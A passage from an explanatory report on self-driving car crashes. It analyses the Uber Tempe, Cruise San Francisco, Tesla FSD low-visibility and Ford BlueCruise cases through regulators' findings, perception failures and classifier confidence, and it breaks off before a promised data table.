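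The evidence against Uber was substantial. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

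Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving vehicles with an operator on board. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee for these vehicles had met only twice.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog's *Report Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019). In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* said carried a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and The Independent reported that Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had left the business, having announced the sale of its self-driving unit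 to the start-up Aurora in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) gave the price as $4 billion.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's seat could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. By the NTSB's figures, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds, so an instant response was not necessary. But the NTSB doubted, as it did in the Autopilot cases, that people can stay attentive through dozens of uneventful trips. Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, but Uber chose a design in which one person's attention was the only remaining protection, and it seldom checked whether that person was paying attention.

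### What Uber repaired

Uber changed all of the rules described above. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber phased out the one-second delay, let the car brake to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. It also put a second operator back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Uber said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms there, but this is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

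Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported that the software predicted she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

This result doesn't show which repair mattered. The NTSB says the new software also contained "other changes", and since that software labelled Herzberg correctly, the classifier or the data feeding it must have improved too. The system might have predicted her crossing from her speed under the old rules if her label had been steady and correct, or from her past positions under the new rules even if the label had kept changing. Uber could have separated the two effects by testing the old classifier with the new rules and the new classifier with the old rules,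 but the NTSB does not report any such test.

### What an explanation of the labels would have added

The perception system produced the unstable labels, but Uber's engineers had written the rules that made them deadly, and anyone with access to the design could read those rules. Because the design was modular, the NTSB could use the log and the rules to explain every wrong path in the timeline without looking inside a neural network.

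The log does not show why the labels kept changing. There are several plausible reasons:

- A person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side, looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and the training data may have contained few such cases.
- At 100 metres, close to the limit of the lidar's range, few laser pulses would have come back from her. This cannot be the whole reason, because the label changed from "bicycle" to "other" when she was less than 30 metres away.
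- Her location may have affected the label. The NTSB writes in one passage that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum took the board's documents to mean that the software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. But the NTSB also describes how the software predicted paths for pedestrians it had identified elsewhere, which would make no sense if it couldn't identify them.

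The published timeline also attributes every label to radar or lidar, not to a camera, although Uber's software combined data from all three and the forward camera recorded Herzberg for the last two seconds before the crash. The camera software may have missed her, or it may have recognised her but the system used the lidar's classification instead.

A faithful explanation of the labels could have shown whether the bicycle or the pedestrian's location confused the classifier. If it was the bicycle, someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley might also be at risk. If it was the location, so was everyone who crossed away from a crosswalk. Engineers with access to the software could also have found out by replaying the recorded data with the bicycle's lidar points removed, or with a crosswalk added to the map, and checking whether the label changed.

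All of this would have come after Herzberg's death. To prevent her death, someone at Uber would have had to notice the problem beforehand, and the clearest warning sign was the changing labels. Uber could have searched its logs for objects whose labels kept switching and then checked what the path predictor did with them. The NTSB does not say whether Uber did this. In its six recommendations, the board asked Uber to complete a safety management system and asked regulators to require safety plans from companies before testing and to review those plans, but it did not ask for an explainable classifier.

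As a defender of interpretability can argue, the rules may have been harmful only because the classifier was unreliable, and engineers who understood its weaknesses might have written better ones. But they needed to know only that the labels were unstable. A rule that keeps an object's past positions protects anyone whose label changes, whatever the reason, although the software may sometimes attach one object's history to another. Retraining the classifier on people with bicycles would have protected them, but perhaps nobody else.

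## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that misread its own collision

The Cruise car in this crash had nobody in it, unlike Uber's test car, which had an operator behind the wheel. Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), had run a driverless taxi service in the city since September 2021. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

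Most of the public evidence comes from two inquiries that Cruise commissioned and released together in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzed the technical root cause. Exponent inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame. The published version of Exponent's report omits large parts of the analysis as confidential business information.

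### Before the impact

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane of Cyril Magnin Street, before the junction with Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and its driver fled.

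The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched her. The figures come from Exponent, except for the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's graphs and reported in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
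| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands face down, 6.5 metres ahead of the point of contact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | A wheel-speed fault triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

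The software had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. Its first failure was in prediction. Cruise used a learned model to predict each object's path, then checked whether any of them conflicted with the car's own. Almost two seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software did not consider collisions between other road users, so the car didn't slow down.

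To avoid the pedestrian, Exponent calculated, the software had to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed. It requested braking about half a second after that. This was still faster than the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds that Exponent allows for a human driver who expects a hazard to react, but the brakes had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

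Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, stresses that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. If the software reacted only when she landed, that is true only if it needed no time to react. Koopman's point is much stronger if the software reacted when the Nissan hit her. By Exponent's own figure, the car had 2.1 seconds between that impact and the last useful moment to brake. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation unless the software needed more than two seconds to react, as a surprised human might at night.

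Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Cruise could argue that the word "or" allows a driver to protect the pedestrian without slowing down.

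Waiting to accelerate would have helped, whatever the law required. If the car had held 5.5 mph until the pedestrian left its lane and then accelerated as it actually did, the recorded speeds imply that it would have been about 20 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5. It could have stopped with more than a second to spare, assuming that she and the Nissan moved as they did. A rule against accelerating towards someone in the car's own lane would have made the car wait, without requiring it to predict the Nissan's collision.

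### Why it pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on how severe it estimated the impact to be. The car either made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, or pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on where on the car the impact occurred.

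The software handled the first of these safely. Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, it was identifying her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. After that it registered only occupied space in front of the car. But its collision rules treated every object, including those it couldn't identify, as a possible person unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large. Exponent therefore found that the classification failure did not contribute to the dragging.

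The software misjudged the location of the impact, which it based on where it had tracked the woman just before contact. By then she was so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track did not match her real position, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It recorded a side impact, rated the collision as less severe than a frontal one, and directed the car to pull over.

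Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid stopping place, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It says a correct map would probably also have kept the car still. The published description lists four possible impact locations (front, rear, left and right) and no category for an uncertain one, although the omitted parts may contain more. A more cautious default that treated an uncertain location as a frontal impact would also have kept the car still.

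A wheel check, rather than the perception system, ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement until one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software classed this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres looking for a place to pull over. The check worked without identifying what was under the car, as sceptics of interpretability would expect of a good backup. But it took four seconds to trigger, and the car needed another three to stop.

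### A person out of view

Koopman calls this problem the "vanishing pedestrian". At Tempe, Uber's software stopped using a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian when its view of her broke up, and it then failed to account for the possibility that she was still nearby.

A human driver who sees someone fall in front of the car, feels a bump and then sees nobody will suspect that the person is underneath. The Cruise car had similar evidence. A camera captured the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the software detected something in the lane and then a collision, and a wheel ran over an obstacle. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to the left side camera until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact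 and would not have driven on without investigating.

One remedy is better perception software that, after losing track of a person, assumes they may still be at their last known position until it has evidence that they have moved away. The other is a rule that after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until somebody has checked. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified.

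The wait could have been short in this case, because Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. According to notes of an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". But a car that waits in its lane after every minor collision blocks traffic, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

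The published analysis doesn't show why the software lost track of her. She was tumbling, then lying down, then partly hidden, and any of these could have caused the failure. An explanation of the network's outputs might have shown why it stopped labelling her a pedestrian, but by Exponent's account that error did not cause the dragging. Engineers needed to know how the software located an impact when it had almost no view of the object. They could have learned that by placing a dummy on the ground in front of the bumper, or by simulating the same situation.

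*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that after the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and simulating comparable collisions to find out when the fault could recur. To run such simulations before the crash, someone would have had to think of the scenario, and Cruise's staff considered it far-fetched even afterwards. Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical" from their discussion of whether the car should have tracked the pedestrian through her collision with the Nissan.

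Road testing alone would have been a poor way to find the fault. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* gives the company's estimate that, without the software update, its cars might have had a similar crash that could cause serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rate, they would average between 0.05 and 0.5 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet could easily have driven as far without having one.

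### What Cruise disclosed, and how far to trust its inquiry

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise did not mention this when it met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. Cruise staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting call the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

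Cruise discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies. But it showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and its press staff kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior members of the team knew otherwise. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company was preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed its car without mentioning the Nissan.

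Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion seem too lenient.

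The inquiry also repeated the company's claim that this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. But the blog post *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi* (2023) lists an earlier one, on 26 August 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph and an ambulance took the person away.

Exponent's work has a similar weakness, because it relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants" and criticises the heavy redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. He also complains that Exponent switches standards, citing the car's superior predictions to justify accelerating towards a pedestrian but human reaction times to excuse hitting her.

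The findings that embarrass Cruise, including the side-impact error and the faulty map, are the most credible, since the company had no reason to invent them. Its claim that the first impact was probably unavoidable is less credible, and Exponent's own braking figures give reason to doubt it.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide. The day after the crash, its engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but chief executive Kyle Vogt and another senior executive decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

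In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision.

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. The official penalties were smaller. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports, and the Justice Department's case led to a $500,000 fine.

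In June 2023, GM's chief executive repeated a forecast that Cruise could generate $50 billion in revenue by 2030, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had any cars driving themselves on public roads.

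## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare and fog, 2023 to 2026

Low sun shining into a camera, or fog over the road, can hide everything ahead from a self-driving car. Cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) have crashed in these conditions, and NHTSA suspects that the software often fails to detect that its cameras cannot see.

FSD, which Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is related to Autopilot but is more capable and also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and it relies on cameras alone.

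### The Arizona crash

On 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m., a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the two helpers, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. This account comes from the Arizona Department of Public Safety, as reported by KQED. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time.

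The woman was Johna Story. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the crash, according to Carscoops. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* calls her death the first known pedestrian fatality tied to FSD, and reports that glare had also impaired the vision of drivers in the earlier collision.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, the company began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA gives both dates but does not say that the report led to the update. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company's crash reporting because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

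Story's family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla said it had changed the cameras on older vehicles.

### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The earlier Autopilot investigation had ended in a recall aimed at driver attention. In ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, Michael Brooks of the non-profit Center for Auto Safety said that the agency had not examined why the cars failed to see emergency vehicles during that investigation. He said it was now questioning the system's ability to detect hazards, whether or not the driver is paying attention.

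On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754. The summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), includes a table listing nine crashes, one death and one injury. Press figures differ because the table also lists two "injury incidents". Just Auto, for example, reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes. The agency's numbers are consistent if it counted the fatal crash as one of the two injury incidents but did not count the death as an injury.

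The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying these crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that Tesla may receive no data from a crash violent enough to disable the car's communications.

The definition also affects the count. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests to Tesla, restricts the case to conditions that the car cannot clear itself. This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle. But it includes any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the final 15 seconds, even if the driver took over before the crash. To turn the count into a rate, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove on FSD in glare or fog. It has asked for monthly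 mileage but not for a breakdown by weather.

### Failing to see, and failing to notice

When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to identify when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. The alleged defect is that this system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. NHTSA's wording leaves unclear whether this happened in all nine crashes. Losing track of the vehicle ahead is dangerous because the software can no longer slow down in response to it. In Culver City in 2018, Autopilot accelerated when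 the vehicle it was following moved aside.

Tesla's analysis found that its updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Those three crashes might still have happened, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. The original detector had failed in all nine crashes, so the figure does not show how often either version works in general. NHTSA faulted the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" in a second summary with the same title, which opened the engineering analysis. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

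At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres per second. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 133 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle.

A driver who is watching the road can see fog or glare without being told, but does not know how much the cameras can still see. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation inside the camera housing, which the driver would notice only by looking at the camera feeds. Tesla's advertising makes the system's limits even harder to judge. NHTSA asked the company to justify 15 promotional statements, including the claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

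Even a prompt warning may not be enough in glare, because the driver faces the same sun. Slowing the car would help whether the system or the driver is in control. NHTSA has asked what the car does with its brakes and steering before it hands over control.

### How glare and fog spoil an image

Fog droplets and dust scatter light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight from elsewhere covers the scene in grey. If an object has contrast *C*₀ close up, its contrast at distance *d* is

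*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*βd*),

where *β* measures the density of the fog. By convention, visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, or about 3/*β*. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, *β* is 0.02 per metre. A car 50 metres ahead keeps 37% of its contrast, and a car 100 metres ahead keeps 14%. The camera loses distant objects first, and a fast car needs to know about those early.

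When a low sun is in the camera's view, the pixels its image falls on reach their maximum value and record only white. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, which adds light to the rest of the image and reduces contrast. If the road has a brightness of 5 units and a car on it has a brightness of 3, their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 25%. Scattered light that adds 20 units to both reduces it to about 4%. If the camera shortens its exposure because of the sun, the shaded rear of a vehicle ahead may appear almost black.

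In April 2025 Tesla said a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. The name suggests the network works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings could preserve faint differences that processing discards, but they could not recover detail lost when pixels reach their maximum or when fog scatters light before it reaches the lens.

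### Why confidence can stay high

A car could handle bad images safely if its network became less confident as the image got worse and the car slowed down in response. This may not happen, for two reasons.

An object detector lists only the objects it finds with enough confidence. When fog hides a car, the detector's confidence that a car is there falls. Once it drops below the threshold, the car disappears from the list, and the planner receives the same list as it would for an empty road. The software would need a separate signal to distinguish an empty road from one it cannot see.

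The other reason concerns the confidence figure itself. A typical classifier computes a raw score *z* for each type of object and converts the scores into shares:

confidence in type *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) / (sum of e^(*zⱼ*) over all types).

The shares always add up to 100%, even if the object fits none of the types. With two types, the shares depend only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a difference of 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%.

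Training pushes the scores apart on the training images but does not control them elsewhere. Many networks behave like a patchwork of linear functions, each covering one region of inputs. As an input moves further from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays within a single region, where the difference between two scores usually keeps growing linearly with distance. Confidence then approaches 100% on an input unlike any in the training data. High confidence therefore does not prove that an image resembles the training images, though real glare may or may not push an image in such a direction.

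Engineers can calibrate a vision model's confidence scores so that nine out of ten labels given at 90% are correct. But they calibrate the scores on the images they have, and if few of those show fog, the scores may be badly wrong in fog.

### Detectors for doubt and for bad images

One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If five networks put the probability of a vehicle at 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is 55%, and the wide spread indicates that this estimate is unreliable. But networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. In thick enough fog, all five may give a similarly low probability for a vehicle that is there.

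An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. It might compare the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images, and flag the image if they differ too much. This works best for unusual inputs, but Tesla's cars encounter low sun every day, so the training data probably contain plenty of glare. The detector may therefore not flag an image in which glare hides the car ahead.

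Tesla appears to use classifiers trained to recognise poor visibility directly. NHTSA names two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each. It also asks for each component's thresholds and its counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Those counts would be far better evidence than Tesla's estimate for nine crashes, if the test images resemble the conditions in which the cars crashed.

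These detectors face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as automatic emergency braking. Suppose a detector checks ten images per second and wrongly flags 1% of clear ones. In half an hour of clear weather, it would raise 180 false flags from 18,000 images. Designers can suppress most of these by waiting to see whether a flag persists, but a car at 65 mph travels 58 metres during a two-second wait. This may be one reason alerts came late in the crashes, although NHTSA was still asking Tesla to describe its detection logic in July 2026.

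In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook a real warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the studies behind the change. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real cases as a result.

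Interpretability has less to offer here than at Tempe. If an image barely shows the car ahead, explaining how the network processed it will not make the car visible. An explanation could still help engineers improve the degradation detector. It might show, for instance, that the detector responds to the headlights other drivers switch on in fog rather than the fog itself, in which case it could fail on an empty road. Engineers could also find that out by testing the detector on foggy images without headlights.

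### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and later switched it off in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two public reasons from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He said that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution because humans drive with eyes and a brain.

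Musk conceded more in private messages to the editor of Electrek, a trade site that is very critical of FSD. He wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made driving less safe. The editor replied that high-definition radars already existed, and says Musk did not respond to this point.

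Musk's argument about noise has some support. Designers often discount radar echoes from stationary objects, and Teslas drove under trailers at Williston and Delray Beach when the company still used radar. Whether a second sensor adds noise depends on how the software combines data from the two sensors.

Suppose a camera estimates the sideways position of a car ahead with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and a radar with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error. Now suppose fog increases the camera's error to 2 metres.

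| How the software estimates position | Error in clear air (m) | Error in fog (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Equal weights | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Best weights for clear air | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Best weights for fog | 0.47 | 0.49 |

In clear air, a badly weighted combination of camera and radar is worse than the camera alone, as Musk said, and even the best combination is barely better. In fog, adding radar cuts the error by three-quarters, but only if the software gives the camera less weight. If it keeps the clear-air weights, most of the benefit disappears, so a car with radar still needs to detect when its cameras are degraded.

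But radar can help with that detection too. If it detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong. A car with only cameras has to assess image quality from the images themselves.

Radar is also good at following a moving vehicle ahead, which is why many cruise control systems use it. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unhindered. If the vehicles that FSD lost track of were moving, even an ordinary radar would probably have detected them, but NHTSA does not say how many were. The stationary 4Runner in Arizona would have been harder to detect.

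Fog and dust scatter the light that lidar uses, so Jalopnik is too generous in claiming that fog, dust and glare have little effect on lidar as well. Lidar is more useful against glare, since it supplies its own light.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker than Musk's argument about noise. Human drivers, who rely on their eyes, also crash in glare, as the earlier collision on Interstate 17 suggests, and a car that matched human vision would have the same weakness. Nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles use radar and lidar alongside cameras, according to ABC News. Electrek reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

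Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek, which had not seen the contents, infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss. NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a vision-only system. The agency has asked for the test records behind it and for any comparisons between versions of the system in poor visibility. A test of the same cars with and without radar would be the best evidence in this dispute. Until such a test is public, the physics and the reports of the system losing track of vehicles favour radar in fog, while Tesla's argument is strongest in clear weather.

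### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting and the radar document. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Electrek reports that NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would be by September 2027. NHTSA then either closes the case or presses for a recall. A recall for the defect as NHTSA defines it could be a software update that detects poor visibility sooner and warns the driver better, without changing the cameras or adding radar.

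In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. The article also reports that on 13 October a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not established that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

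## Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

In early 2024, two Fords with BlueCruise switched on drove into stopped cars at night, killing three people. The crashes happened even though BlueCruise uses radar as well as cameras. Critics of Tesla's camera-only design argue that radar would detect hazards that cameras miss.

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that, like Autopilot, combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. On certain mapped highways the driver may let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph but must keep watching the road. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with a forward camera, five radars and a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

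### Two crashes in eight days

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The speed limit was 70 mph. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas standard for intoxication, though investigators could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on his car's central screen, and told police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

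At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford then hit the Elantra. It killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. She was probably also using her phone.

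Recorders in both cars show that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision. Emergency braking was switched on in both, but the software never triggered it.

The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module should have logged what the sensors detected, but it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. Police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car itself still had power. Only the Philadelphia car's log shows how the software interpreted the road ahead.

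### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia module saved its readings every fifth of a second, starting two seconds before impact. BlueCruise tracks several objects at once, but the module logs only the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the car's lane. It also logs a confidence level from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the recorded speeds and the assumption that the car brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared (1 g) after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The NTSB makes similar assumptions in its braking example.

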